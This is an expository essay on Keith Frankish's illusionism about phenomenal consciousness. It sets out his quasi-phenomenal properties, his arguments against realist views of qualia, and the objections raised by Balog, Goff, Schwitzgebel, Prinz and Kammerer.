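# Keith Frankish's Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness

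## What does Frankish say is an illusion?

Illusionism about consciousness is the view that seeing, tasting and being in pain are real states, but that they only seem to have the inner "feel" most philosophers ascribe to them. The philosopher Keith Frankish named the position in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). It remains a minority view, and many people find it ludicrous when they first hear it, partly because they think it denies more than it does.

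In the interview *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (2022), Frankish introduces phenomenal properties, also called qualia (singular quale), with the example of looking at a cloudless sky and attending to its blue. Physics describes light and surfaces, but its description does not include the quality you seem to be aware of. A natural conclusion is that the quality is in your mind, put there by the light. A phenomenal property is a supposed qualitative feel that makes an experience like something to undergo, and to be phenomenally conscious is to have experiences with such properties. Frankish uses "experience" to mean a mental state that comes directly from a sensory system and is defined by what it does. This leaves open whether experiences also have phenomenal properties.

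Moving the blue into the mind creates a new difficulty for science, because nobody finds a blue quality in the brain either. The difficulty is clearer with pain. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024), Frankish describes pain in one sense as a vast reaction to harmful stimuli, made up of physiological, psychological and behavioural changes. In the phenomenal sense, pain is a subjective awfulness distinct from all those reactions. It seems that neuroscience could explain all the reactions without ever explaining the awfulness. The philosopher David Chalmers coined the name "the hard problem" for the problem of explaining how physical processes give rise to phenomenal properties.

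### The 2016 article and its name

Frankish did not claim to have invented the view. Daniel Dennett had attacked qualia in print since 1988, Georges Rey had argued along similar lines since 1992, and U. T. Place had described phenomenal properties as "mythological" in 1956. But the position lacked a good label. Frankish thought "eliminativism" suggested that belief in phenomenal consciousness is a mere mistake of theory, that whoever gives it up must also give up beliefs, desires and the rest of everyday psychology, and that all talk of feels has to go. He did not want the view to require any of these. "Irrealism" seemed wrong too, since illusions are themselves real and can be powerful. He also liked the comparison with visual illusions because, as he later explained in the interview with Sklutová, the inclination to believe in mental qualities persists even in someone whom argument has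 convinced that there are none.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* built a special issue around the article, with seventeen commentaries and Frankish's reply, *Not Disillusioned* (2016). He sorted the commentators he answered into advocates, explorers, sceptics and opponents. The article offers a research programme, and Frankish says in it that he gives no detailed theory.

### Three ways to treat an anomaly

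Frankish introduces his position through an analogy with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. Suppose people appear to have this power and established science can't explain it. We could accept that the power is real and radically revise physics to include psychic forces. We could accept that it is real but look for a familiar cause, such as electromagnetism. Or we could conclude that nobody has the power and try to explain how the illusion is produced.

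Theories of consciousness divide in the same way. Radical realists hold that phenomenal consciousness is real and that explaining it would take major additions to science. Frankish includes here dualists, those who appeal to new physics, and "mysterians", who suspect that the explanation is beyond us. Conservative realists also think phenomenal consciousness is real, but expect to explain it in physical terms with existing science or modest extensions of it. Most physicalist theories are of this kind. Illusionists agree with the radicals that phenomenal properties would be deeply anomalous, and with the conservatives that science needs no revolution. They reconcile these claims by denying that experiences have phenomenal properties. This replaces the hard problem with the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem so vividly to have phenomenal properties if they have none.

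The comparison is a little loaded, since most readers already think psychokinesis is a trick. It establishes only that denying the reality of phenomenal consciousness is an option.

### Quasi-phenomenal redness

If introspection (the processes by which a mind represents its own current states) gets experiences wrong, something about the experiences must cause the error. Frankish calls this a quasi-phenomenal property, which is a physical, non-phenomenal property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal.

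When someone sees a ripe tomato, light from it reaches the eye and the visual system enters a certain state. One of that state's many physical properties, possibly a messy compound not otherwise worth singling out, triggers an introspective representation of the experience as having a simple reddish feel. That property is quasi-phenomenal redness. It is not itself red or "feely", and is named only for its usual effect on introspection. In his reply to the commentators, Frankish allows that the physical properties behind a single phenomenal concept (a concept we use to think about what an experience is like) may have nothing in common except that they trigger that concept.

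Neuroscientists might struggle to find such a property, but once they had found it, it would not raise the hard problem of consciousness. Frankish thinks introspection has access only to properties of this kind. Weak illusionists think instead that phenomenal properties are real but lack some of the features they seem to have, such as being private or ineffable.

### What goes and what stays

Frankish denies that any experience has a phenomenal property. His claim is about what things in our world are like, so phenomenal properties may still exist as properties, provided nothing has them. They are also still intentional objects, which are whatever a thought or representation is about, whether or not it exists. For example, a dragon can be the intentional object of a child's fear.

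Frankish accepts most of what people ordinarily mean by conscious life. We see, hear, taste and feel pain, these episodes affect us powerfully, and we are introspectively aware of them, though in a partial and distorted way. Many judgements based on experience are also still true. *Not Disillusioned* gives the example of a red postbox. If red is a way of reflecting light, Frankish may be right that he is seeing a red postbox, and wrong only if he adds that the experience has a reddish feel. Galen Strawson has charged that on this view nobody has ever suffered; Frankish replies that he is offering an account of what suffering is. His claim concerns the nature of experience, not its extent. Some philosophers argue that the visual world is a "grand illusion", far patchier and less stable than it seems, but one could reject that entirely and still be an illusionist in Frankish's sense.

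Even sympathetic commentators found the word "illusion" misleading. Nicholas Humphrey, whose theory Frankish had used as a model, called it "bad politics", and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano preferred to describe consciousness as a useful caricature of something real. Frankish replied by distinguishing two things the word had covered. The first is the sketchy picture that introspection gives of the brain's own activity. This picture is distorted, but it may also carry valuable information and be well designed for its job, like the icons on a computer desktop. The second is the judgement we base on this picture, and only this is straightforwardly an error. We judge that we are acquainted with an inner world of intrinsic feels, meaning that we are aware of it directly and not through any representation.

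Frankish says that consciousness exists, in what he calls an inclusive sense of the word. He uses "consciousness" for the states that philosophers describe as phenomenal, whether they turn out to be genuinely phenomenal or only quasi-phenomenal. Realists and illusionists can agree that these states exist and disagree about what they are. His 2023 essay "What Is Illusionism?", quoted in Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, makes the same point by comparison with a rainbow, which is real as an optical effect of sunlight on water droplets but illusory as a coloured arc standing somewhere over the fields.

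Opponents do not accept Frankish's use of "conscious". In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) describes strong illusionism as the view "that we are not conscious at all". The disagreement is less factual than it looks, because Balog and Frankish both know which properties Frankish rejects. They differ over whether the ordinary word "conscious" includes those properties in its meaning, as Balog's description assumes, or picks out certain familiar states and leaves their nature open. The second, inclusive sense lets the two sides argue about the same thing, but adopting it does not show that Frankish has kept what Balog cares about.

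### "What it is like", and whether we are zombies

Much of the literature takes its definition of consciousness from Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that an organism has conscious states if there is something it is like to be that organism. Frankish thinks the phrase has two readings. On the usual reading, an experience is like something because it has phenomenal properties, and Frankish denies that any experience is like something in this sense. On the other reading, an experience is like something for a creature if the creature represents the experience to itself, much as a tree is like something for a creature that represents the tree. Illusionists accept that experiences are like something in this second sense, which is functional, meaning that it concerns causes and effects. But they think these representations are inaccurate because they attribute phenomenal properties to experiences.

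On the second reading, a creature that never introspectively represented its own experiences would have experiences that were like nothing for it. By 2024 Frankish was locating consciousness in the processes that introspection monitors, and saying that the monitoring merely disposes us to believe that those processes have some further aspect. On this later view, a creature could be conscious even if its experiences were not like anything in the second sense.

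Frankish's answer about zombies also depends on the two readings. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined physical and functional duplicate of a person that lacks phenomenal consciousness. Frankish accepts that we are zombies in this technical sense, if phenomenal consciousness is all a zombie lacks. But he rejects the usual picture of a zombie as a creature in which, as Chalmers put it, "all is dark inside". A zombie has the same introspective mechanisms as we do, so on the second reading there is something it is like to be one. Frankish says that people who imagine a zombie as blank within are illegitimately imagining a creature whose introspection differs from ours.

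Someone may reply that it is easy to imagine a creature that believes it has a rich inner life but has none. Frankish is not sure this is obvious. He adds that the illusion may depend not only on beliefs but also on a great array of sensory states and the thoughts, motives and emotions they set off. If we knew everything about those, he says, we could not clearly imagine a creature that had them all but lacked an inner life like ours. He concedes that this is easy to say, and that illusionists have yet to show how it could be true. He is right to concede this, because his answer about zombies depends on a solution to the illusion problem, which nobody has found yet.

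### King Lear and the talk of feels

People will go on describing pains as sharp and coffee as bitter, and Frankish does not object. He compares such talk to the way we discuss plays. He imagines Lucy, who comes out of a performance of *King Lear* and says that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. She is talking about a fictional agony and responding to it as if it were real, which is the point of going to a play. She does not mean the actor's words and gestures, which caused the impression of anguish but were not themselves heart-breaking. Frankish suggests that everyday talk about the quality of experience works in the same way, except that most of us are like naive theatregoers who take the action for real. He thinks scientists should treat such reports as fictions that hold clues to what the brain is doing. They could redefine "phenomenal property" to mean the quasi-phenomenal one, much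 as colour scientists redefined colours as whatever causes our colour sensations, but he thinks they would do better to drop the term.

Frankish changes the emphasis in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change* (2025), where he writes that when we call a pain sharp and stabbing we are talking about "something real and important", though not something irreducibly subjective. In the Lear comparison, talk of feels is about a fiction, with real properties as its cause, whereas in the 2025 account it is about something real but describes it misleadingly. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Frankish had already allowed in the 2016 article that phenomenal concepts track properties with real effects. The later version is still easier to accept, since a patient describing a pain to a doctor is surely trying to report something that is actually happening.

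### A definition that moved

Frankish has also changed his account of what makes a property phenomenal, and so of what he is denying, as he says in a footnote to *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*.

In 2016 Frankish emphasized the anomalousness of phenomenal properties. Philosophers describe these properties as simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private and immediately apprehended, and many think that science cannot explain them. But anomalousness is a poor way to define them, because what counts as an anomaly depends partly on the science of the day. To say what a realist believes in beyond quasi-phenomenal properties, Frankish resorted to words like "qualitative" and "feely". In his commentary, *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) observed that "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" are technical terms that philosophers define by means of one another.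 If the terms have no other definition, denying that there are phenomenal properties is as uninformative as affirming it.

"What Is Illusionism?" (2023) instead defines phenomenal properties by their resistance to functional characterisation, meaning that no account of causes and effects can capture them. This criterion is more definite, but if it is the only test, it seems to classify one illusionist's proposal as realist. In his commentary on the 2016 article, Derk Pereboom suggested that quasi-phenomenal properties might consist partly of absolutely intrinsic features of matter, which underlie its causal powers but are not themselves functional. Frankish found the idea unpersuasive but still discussed it as a form of illusionism.

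Since 2024, Frankish has treated irreducible subjectivity as "the heart of the matter". The idea comes from Nagel's claim that the facts of experience are accessible from only one point of view. An irreducibly subjective property is one that only the subject can access, and that nobody could observe publicly or describe in third-person terms. The 2025 article describes qualia as both resistant to functional description and irreducibly subjective, while the Closer to Truth summary, which Frankish verified in September 2025, emphasizes subjectivity.

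The change lets Frankish state what he denies without using the word "feel", and say what kind of subjectivity he keeps. Experiences are subjective in that they express an organism's own take on what is stimulating it, and private in that others often find them hard to detect. *Are Feels Real?*, an essay critical of his view, objects that this account makes a person's pain as objective as a chair or a table. Frankish does hold that pain is open to public investigation in principle, so he and his critic disagree about this claim.

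The new definition does narrow the target, however. In the 2016 article, Frankish denied that experiences have qualitative properties "whether physical or non-physical". That contradicts a conservative realist who thinks that feels are real, qualitative and physical, and that a good enough neuroscience could observe them from outside. The later denial does not contradict her view, because she never said that feels were irreducibly subjective. Frankish asks how her realism then differs from illusionism. That is a fair question, but she could answer that she affirms the qualitative character he rejects. To rule that answer out, he needs a separate argument that nothing qualitative remains once irreducible subjectivity is removed.

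## Why deny phenomenal properties instead of explaining them?

Frankish had been working on an argument of that kind since well before 2016. It is aimed at conservative realists, who are usually weak illusionists too. They accept that experiences have feels but deny that these feels are private, ineffable (impossible to put into words) or intrinsic. In this debate, a feel is intrinsic if an experience has it independently of what the experience represents. If the reddish feel of seeing a tomato were intrinsic, an experience that represented something else could, in principle, have the same feel.

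### Classic, diet and zero qualia

Frankish gave an early version of the argument in *Qualia: The real thing* (2007), a guest post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. There he distinguishes classic, diet and zero qualia. Classic qualia are ineffable, intrinsic and private. Diet qualia are the "subjective feels" that physicalists usually offer to explain instead, which may turn out to have none of those features. Zero qualia, which he later called quasi-phenomenal properties, are whatever properties of an experience lead someone to judge that it has classic qualia.

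Frankish says he understands the classic and zero notions of qualia but not the diet one. Diet qualia must be more than zero qualia, because a state could presumably dispose you to judge that it has classic qualia without being like anything to undergo. The extra element is a subjective feel, but he can't see what a feel would be if it were not intrinsic, ineffable and private. A physicalist may answer that diet qualia only seem to have those features. Frankish replies that if "seem" means that they dispose us to judge that they have the features, they are zero qualia again. If it means some further kind of seeming, that looks just like the classic feel the physicalist was trying to avoid. In *Quining diet qualia*, Frankish (2012) concludes that stripping qualia of these features leaves no "phenomenal residue".

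In his 2016 article, Frankish turns this into a dilemma for conservative realism. If the property that remains merely causes us to represent a feel, strong illusionism is right. If it is genuinely "feely", it is as hard to explain in physical terms as before, and radical realism is right.

Frankish suspects that most reductive theories of consciousness are covertly illusionist. His example is higher-order perception theory, which holds that an experience becomes phenomenally conscious when a kind of inner sense perceives it. Frankish grants that a creature with such a sense might well come to think that its experiences had an intrinsic quality. But this explains why the creature thinks so, and the theory was meant to explain the quality itself.

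The example is good, but the general argument is a challenge rather than a proof. Frankish hasn't found any content in the diet notion and doubts that anyone will. A realist who thinks the feel of pain is too basic to define in other terms won't be surprised by this.

### Defining consciousness by pointing

Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, tries to meet the challenge with examples instead of an analysis. His positive examples include a headache, "Happy Birthday" sung in your head, the fear after a near-accident, and a dream. He contrasts these with negative examples, such as the growth of your fingernails or your disposition to answer "twenty-four" if asked what six times four is. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious thing that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. You could teach someone the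 word "pink" in the same way, without settling the metaphysics of colour. Schwitzgebel says his definition involves none of the dubious commitments on Frankish's list.

Frankish also wants to avoid defining consciousness so thinly that it becomes zero qualia. He therefore requires that the concept let us wonder, at least briefly, how consciousness relates to any given functional process. For instance, we can wonder whether a snail is conscious, even though it presumably never judges that its experiences have a feel. We couldn't wonder this if consciousness were by definition a disposition to make such judgements.

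Frankish accepts Schwitzgebel's definition and says it is compatible with illusionism. He agrees that the examples share a feature, but thinks the feature is having properties that dispose us to judge that phenomenal properties are present. Schwitzgebel says this is not the feature he means. But he allows that later inquiry may show the feature he does mean to be functional, so he can't rule out Frankish's candidate in advance. If scientists did vindicate that candidate, Schwitzgebel could conclude that they had discovered what phenomenal consciousness is, while Frankish could take the same result to mean that it doesn't exist.

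In *Inflate and Explode* (2020), Schwitzgebel argues that illusionists build some dubious property, such as irreducibility, into the concept of consciousness and then deny that anything satisfies it. The charge has more force now that Frankish treats irreducible subjectivity as the central issue, though he can reply that many realists made it central themselves. In 2007 Frankish had complained that the diet notion misleads us into thinking that both sides can agree on what needs explaining, but in 2016 he conceded some ground by thanking Schwitzgebel for a neutral description of it.

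Mandik worries that the classic notion may have the same problem as the diet one. Besides complaining that the definitions are circular, he argues that a radical realist can at least look inward and say "properties like that", since she thinks they are there. Illusionists think there is nothing there to point at, so they have trouble saying what the illusion is an illusion of. Mandik recommends that we stop using the term "phenomenal properties", a position he calls "qualia quietism".

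Frankish replies that people pick up the concept through a sort of language game. They attend to the smell of coffee, ask where the colour of an after-image is, imagine zombies, and learn from science that colours are really "in" us. Then they add theoretical claims, for example that the qualities are private and ineffable. He claims only that the concept has enough content for a denial to mean something, not that it is fully coherent. This account seems right for classic qualia. It also explains why he finds the diet notion empty, since a believer in diet qualia plays the same game and then takes back the theoretical claims that gave the concept much of its content.

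### Feelings inside thoughts

In *Illusionism's discontent*, Balog defends conservative realism by explaining why feels would seem non-physical even if they were physical. Chemistry explains why water is transparent, but no amount of neuroscience seems to explain why a certain brain state feels giddy. This is called the explanatory gap. The phenomenal concept strategy, which began with the philosopher Brian Loar, attributes the gap to the concepts we use to think about experiences, not to the experiences themselves.

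On Balog's version, when you attend to a feeling of excitement and think about it, the feeling is part of the thought, whereas your concept of water contains no water. The thought is about the feeling partly because it contains the feeling. Because you think of excitement by means of excitement, you grasp it richly but without any information about its causes or functions. Such information will therefore never seem to add up to the feeling, and this gap will puzzle us whether or not physicalism is true.

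Frankish objects that containing something is not the same as representing it. Putting iron filings into a mental symbol wouldn't make it represent iron. His more serious objection is that Balog explains why feels might seem non-physical but not how they could be physical. A concept could also contain the belief it refers to, for example, and we could still readily accept that the belief is a brain state. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that there is no stable position between physicalist illusionism and giving up physicalism, though he gives up physicalism and remains an illusionist.

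In her 2023 article, Balog imagines "yogi concepts", which pick out unfelt brain states by including them in the thought. Yogis would not find these states mysterious, so she infers that any good explanation of our own puzzlement has to mention consciousness. But the example also shows, as Frankish had already said, that inclusion alone does not produce the explanatory gap.

Balog accepts that her explanation works only in phenomenal terms, and that nobody could derive it from physics without leaving another gap. She denies that this matters, because a gap in explanation need not be a gap in nature. Dualists insist that this one is also a gap in nature, and she calls the result a stalemate. She complains that illusionists are ready to doubt consciousness but not the dualist's principle that connects the two gaps. Frankish says that some physicalists may be content to live with an explanatory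 gap, and that others may prefer an illusion they can explain. This is a reason to pursue his programme, but it doesn't refute Balog.

In *Against Illusionism* (2016), Jesse Prinz defends identifying phenomenal qualities with physical or functional states. As Frankish reports the argument, scientists never deduce identities but infer them from correlations and partial explanations, so a theory that explains enough of the features of consciousness justifies its identity claim. Frankish agrees that we may first accept an identity on such grounds, but says that we then expect to make it intelligible. He calls a theory that explains everything about experience except its feel "too partial".

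Prinz could answer that identities don't need further explanation. Once we know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why he was. But this answer helps only if the brain state really has the character we ascribe to it when we call it a feel, and Frankish denies that it does.

### Adding feels to physics

Frankish argues against radical realists that we shouldn't revise our picture of the world so drastically while more modest options remain, especially on the basis of something as parochial as human introspection. He also thinks radical realists can't keep the common-sense idea that pain affects us because of how it feels. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, no causal role is left for non-physical feels.

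Philip Goff replies in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?* that a claim may contradict science, as creationism does, or merely add to it, as belief in a God who never intervenes may do. He thinks realism about consciousness only adds to it. He doubts that anyone has properly defended the principle that physical events always have sufficient physical causes, and he describes a view, Russellian monism, on which feelings have effects even if the principle is true. On this view, physical science describes what matter does but not what it is in itself. Suppose hunger always accompanies stimulation of a certain part of the hypothalamus. Neuroscience describes what the stimulation does, and the feeling of hunger may be what the stimulation is in itself. The feeling would then have all the effects that the stimulation has.

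Frankish concedes that a view of this kind need not contradict science, but he objects that it explains nothing. He says it makes no predictions about behaviour and takes as its data private episodes that nobody can compare across people or check over time. But Goff thinks introspection gives us reason to believe in feels, much as the senses give us reason to believe in tables. He was not offering a way to predict behaviour. He adds that physics made its great advances after Galileo had set sensory qualities aside, so its success is no evidence that those qualities don't exist. If introspection does give us reason to believe in feels, we still have that reason even though feels are useless to science.

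Illusionists also face a problem about causation, since phenomenal properties that don't exist can't affect behaviour. In the 2016 article, Frankish suggested that these properties are "causally potent" as intentional objects, in the way that stories and ideas are. Georges Rey pointed out that a non-existent thing has no effects; only the representation of it does. Frankish agreed and said he had phrased the passage loosely. On the corrected view, someone in pain reaches for an aspirin because of real bodily and mental states, including a representation of an awful feel, but not because of the feel itself. This gives up part of the common-sense idea that Frankish had accused radical realists of losing.

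### The debunking argument

Frankish also has two positive arguments for distrusting introspection about feels. Chalmers had stated the first of them in 1996 without endorsing it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical causes fully explain what people say and believe about phenomenal consciousness.
2. Phenomenal properties are non-physical and play no part in those causes.
3. If causes unconnected with a thing fully explain our beliefs about it, we have reason to discount the beliefs and regard the thing as illusory.
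4. So we have reason to regard phenomenal consciousness as illusory.

We reason like this about UFOs. If weather balloons and excitement account for all the reports, the reports are no evidence of visitors.

The full explanation mentioned in the first premise does not exist yet, as Balog points out. The second premise is a bigger limitation, because conservative realists reject it. If a feeling of pain is a brain state, it probably helps cause the belief that one is in pain, and a neuroscientist who explained the belief would be describing the feeling under another name. The argument also doesn't work against Goff's Russellian monist, who holds that feels are the inner nature of the physical causes. It is a problem mainly for dualists who think feels have no influence on what we say about them. Even against them, it shows only that our beliefs are no evidence for feels, and Frankish needs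 his appeal to economy to conclude that there are none.

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) made a separate research problem of the missing explanation of why we think consciousness is hard to explain. He returned to the illusionists' argument in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020), one of three replies to commentators on the 2018 article.

### The argument from anomalousness

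The other argument does not require phenomenal properties to be non-physical. It requires only that they seem anomalous:

1. Phenomenal properties seem to resist physical explanation, and we seem able to detect them only from the subject's own perspective.
2. If a property seems anomalous in this way, and we could be mistaken about its existence, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory.
3. We are aware of our own mental states only through mental representations of them.
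4. Representations can be inaccurate, and we cannot check introspective ones by introspecting.
5. So we could be mistaken about the existence of phenomenal properties.
6. So the best explanation is that they are illusory.

Frankish supports the third premise by imagining a creature that has phenomenal properties but no representations of them. It couldn't notice, remember, fear or mention these properties. They would make no difference to its mental life, so if our own phenomenal properties affect our mental lives, we must represent them.

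Frankish says that even a "remote possibility" of error would be enough for a strong inference to illusion. This inference is too quick. Balog observes that illusionism about the external world also fits our data in a sense, and we could be mistaken about tables too, yet nobody concludes that tables are illusory. Frankish can answer that tables, unlike phenomenal properties, are not anomalous. But then the anomaly has to outweigh whatever evidence introspection provides, and we can't judge the strength of that evidence from the mere possibility of error.

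Frankish adds that we do not find the properties that introspection represents when we inspect brains from outside. A conservative realist holds that we do find them, as neural states that nobody would recognise from outside as feels. So this argument, too, depends on Frankish having already answered the conservative realist.

### Is consciousness simply a datum?

Many realists will object that a theory of consciousness has to explain the fact that we have phenomenal experiences, so a theory that denies this fact denies the data. Chalmers gives a "Moorean" version of the objection, on which it is obvious that we have phenomenal experiences, and more obvious than any premise an illusionist could use to deny it. François Kammerer, an illusionist, argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that defenders of the Moorean argument cannot give this claim the kind of support the argument needs.

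Realists usually explain why feels are so certain by appealing to acquaintance, a direct awareness of them. If we do have this awareness, the third premise above is false. Chalmers holds that whenever a subject has a phenomenal property, the subject is acquainted with it. Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in her 2016 commentary that having an experiential property and being aware of having it may be the same thing. If they are, no error could arise between having the property and being aware of it. *The Realist Dilemma* (Beghetto 2024) examines a recent version of the appeal to acquaintance by Anna Giustina, who thinks a "primitive" form of introspection could give us this kind of knowledge.

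Frankish replies that knowledge by acquaintance, however certain, could not affect anything we think or say. We have to represent a pain to report it, or even to think silently that it is certain, and representations can be wrong. So when a philosopher writes that she cannot be mistaken about her pain, a fallible representation has led her to write it.

Goff answers that acquaintance is itself a way of representing, so when I am acquainted with pain, I represent it to myself. Balog's self-including thoughts would be a case of this, since the thought could not occur without the pain. Frankish, following Rey, thinks some mechanism would still have to read off the included feel and pass it on to the rest of the mind, and that this mechanism could fail. Prinz proposes that brain states reveal themselves simply by being available to higher cognition. Frankish says we would then learn what the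 states represent, but not what they are like in themselves.

Goff's other answer is harder to dismiss. He asks why a datum has to be certain, since we trust our eyes even though they are fallible. Frankish agrees that it doesn't, and says he is happy to argue with realists who treat introspection as ordinary, questionable evidence. His point about thought and speech works well against the claim that we know feels infallibly, but it does little against this more modest realism.

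Dennett's example of change blindness is a problem for both kinds of realist. People often fail to notice a repeated change of colour in a picture if a brief blank separates the two versions. If their phenomenal properties changed before they noticed, our feels may be changing all the time without our knowledge. If the properties didn't change until then, the feels look like products of our judgements, which is roughly what illusionists think. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, generalises the worry. He sorts realist views into four kinds, by whether our knowledge of an experience could be wrong and whether consciousness needs both the experience and the knowledge of it, and argues that all four are incoherent. A modest realist can accept that we sometimes miss changes in our own feels, as we miss changes in our surroundings. But she then has to give up the claim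 that we can't be wrong about them, which was many people's reason for thinking illusionism absurd.

Nida-Rümelin would not give up the idea that we are directly acquainted with phenomenal properties. Frankish cannot see how a physical property could reveal itself directly to a physical system, so he concludes that the sense of acquaintance is part of the illusion. Nida-Rümelin is not a physicalist, so she does not need to draw that conclusion. She accepts that theoretical considerations would favour illusionism if it could be true, but she thinks it is necessarily false.

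## How can experience merely seem to have phenomenal properties?

Other philosophers besides Nida-Rümelin think illusionism could not possibly be true. John Searle put the thought simply in 1997 when he wrote that, for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality". A drawing can look like an impossible object without being one, but if seeing a lawn seems to give you an experience with a greenish feel, Searle's principle implies that you do have such an experience. Beghetto observes that many realists treat a principle of this kind as irrefutable.

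### Two meanings of "seeming"

Frankish thinks the objection depends on what "seeming" means. Illusionists mean that the mind represents itself as having a greenish experience, which it can do without having one, much as a map can show an island that isn't there. If seeming instead meant having an inner experience with that same greenish feel, nobody could seem to have a greenish experience without really having it. Frankish thinks the content of an introspective representation depends on its causes and functions, so he rejects the possible reply that the representation would need a greenish feel of its own.

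Pereboom concedes more, allowing that the introspective representation also seems to have a feel, and he treats this as a further illusion. This could lead to a regress, but Frankish thinks it would stop quickly, because mental states seem to have feels only when we introspect them and our capacity to introspect is limited. He finds the proposal coherent but odd, because he sees no reason why representing an experience should feel like having it.

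In another version of the objection, someone who isn't sure that there is a green patch on the wall can cautiously say that there seems to be one, but she can't sensibly retreat again and say that there seems to seem to be one. Frankish agrees that we have no everyday way of correcting sincere and attentive reports like hers. But being careful about the wall doesn't make her infallible about her own mind. He borrows Dennett's suggestion that her authority may be like a storyteller's authority over a fiction.

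These replies show that Searle's principle assumes what is in dispute, but they leave open whether representations without feels could account for how a lawn looks to us. Frankish says that explaining the content of these representations is itself a major challenge.

Realists also have trouble keeping appearance and reality together, as Dennett's dilemma about change blindness showed. A realist who missed a change of colour could say that she doesn't know whether the feel changed before she noticed, but Frankish doubts that anything could then settle the matter. Amber Ross, another commentator on his article, argues that any view on which our beliefs help determine the character of our experience is already illusionist, because real properties don't depend on what we believe about them. But believing that you are about to panic can help cause a real panic, so Ross needs the stronger claim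 that the belief constitutes the feel and doesn't merely cause it.

### Why this illusion is hard to imagine

When you learn that two lines in a drawing are equal, although one looks longer, you have no difficulty understanding how that could be so. Illusionism is different. Kammerer points out that people don't just disbelieve it but struggle to make sense of it. In his 2016 commentary, which Frankish summarises, he suggests that introspection relies on an innate theory of how we know things. According to this theory, we learn about the world through experiences, and a deceptive experience affects the mind exactly as an accurate one would, except that its object is absent. This works well for a hallucinated dagger, but it leads to a contradiction when the object is itself an experience, such as a pain:

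1. In a deceptive experience of a pain, you would be affected just as you are in an accurate one, but without the pain.
2. In an accurate experience of a pain, you are in pain, and being in pain is part of how you are affected.
3. So in the deceptive case you would both be in pain and not be in pain.

If Kammerer is right, we can't state illusionism coherently with our everyday concept of illusion. We need a technical concept, such as that of an inaccurate representation that the mind systematically produces in certain circumstances and that better knowledge doesn't remove. Kammerer's *The illusion of conscious experience* returns to this problem, calling it the "illusion meta-problem". His claim that we have an innate theory of experience is a psychological hypothesis, and a realist could accept it and add that the theory is correct about pain. Frankish agrees that Kammerer's explanation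 would show only that illusionism's apparent absurdity is weak evidence against it, not that illusionism is true.

People also ask who the audience for the illusion is. Frankish answers that it is the whole organism, with many unintelligent subsystems sharing the work of reacting to the illusion. He thinks introspective representations no more need an inner observer than perceptual ones do.

### What a solution would have to explain

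To solve the illusion problem, illusionists have to say which introspective representations mislead us, and how these can represent phenomenal properties if nothing has any. They can't say that introspection itself has phenomenal properties, because they would then have to explain those. They also need to explain why the illusion is so strong that it persists even in convinced illusionists.

Much of this work also belongs to Chalmers's meta-problem, the problem of explaining why we think consciousness is hard to explain. A realist can work on the meta-problem too, but will expect the hard problem to remain once the meta-problem is solved. In *The Meta-Problem is The Problem of Consciousness* (2019), Frankish argues that nothing would remain. Suppose we had explained all our intuitions about consciousness in neutral terms, without assuming that phenomenal properties exist. Anyone who still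 insisted that consciousness itself needed explaining would have to justify that claim, which Frankish calls the "hard meta-problem". Conservative realists can answer this as they answer the debunking argument, by saying that the neutral explanation already describes feels.

Prinz suspects that the illusion may be as hard to explain as real phenomenal consciousness, and may require similar resources. Frankish replies that the more magical something seems, the easier it usually is to fake it than to produce it. But an illusionist about consciousness has to explain what happens in the spectators' minds, which a conjuror can take for granted. Frankish thinks this worry gets its force from the intuition that the illusion would have to be as magical as the reality. He adds that we may come to see our inner lives differently as we learn more, as we see a trick differently once we know how it is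 done. This is a prediction, and Prinz's doubt remains until someone has a detailed theory.

### Tracking something while getting it wrong

Humphrey's favourite comparison is with the Penrose triangle, a figure that appears to show three straight beams joined at right angles into a closed triangle, which is impossible in three-dimensional space. But the psychologist Richard Gregory made an ungainly object, which Humphrey calls the Gregundrum, that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from exactly the right angle. Humphrey proposes that the brain similarly creates a state that seems phenomenal when we introspect it but looks unremarkable from other perspectives.

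Frankish uses the example against Tartaglia, who finds it implausible that our concepts of feels could represent brain states while misrepresenting them so badly. If you had to pick out Gregundra from a pile of similar structures, the best test would be whether a structure can look like a Penrose triangle. Your visual system would misrepresent its shape as an impossible one, but you would still sort the pile correctly. Frankish thinks no accurate visual concept could pick them out as reliably, because what Gregundra have in common is that they produce the illusion. The concept of a reddish feel might track quasi-phenomenal redness in the same way.

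This answers Tartaglia's worry, but it leaves open the harder question of how we could represent a reddish feel. The Penrose triangle is impossible only as a whole, so we can represent it by combining familiar edges and corners. It is much less clear what we could combine to represent a reddish feel.

### Concepts of things that don't exist

Balog argues that if nothing has phenomenal properties, either it is a miracle that we have concepts of them or those concepts are meaningless "mental junk". She thinks phenomenal concepts have no parts, so we can't form them by combining other concepts, the way we form the concept of a unicorn by adding a horn to a horse. The philosopher Joseph Levine similarly doubts that we could explain the richness of our thoughts about experience without real phenomenal properties.

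Illusionists can't easily accept that a concept gets its content from causal contact with what it refers to. Frankish prefers the view that a phenomenal concept gets its content from its role in the mind, including its links to other concepts, sensory representations, and our reactions and behaviour. He also suggests that phenomenal concepts may be hybrids of two simpler elements.

Someone looking at a tomato can think of "this kind of phenomenal property" by combining a general idea with an ability. The idea is of a phenomenal property as something simple, intrinsic, immediately known and open to introspection. We might be born with this idea, learn it from others or work it out for ourselves. The ability is to recognise a sensory state when it recurs, without knowing what it consists of. If illusionism is true, she is recognising a complex physical property, which doesn't fit the general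 idea, so the combined concept refers to nothing. Frankish compares her to a gullible guest at a séance who says "that kind of ectoplasm" about something real that isn't ectoplasm.

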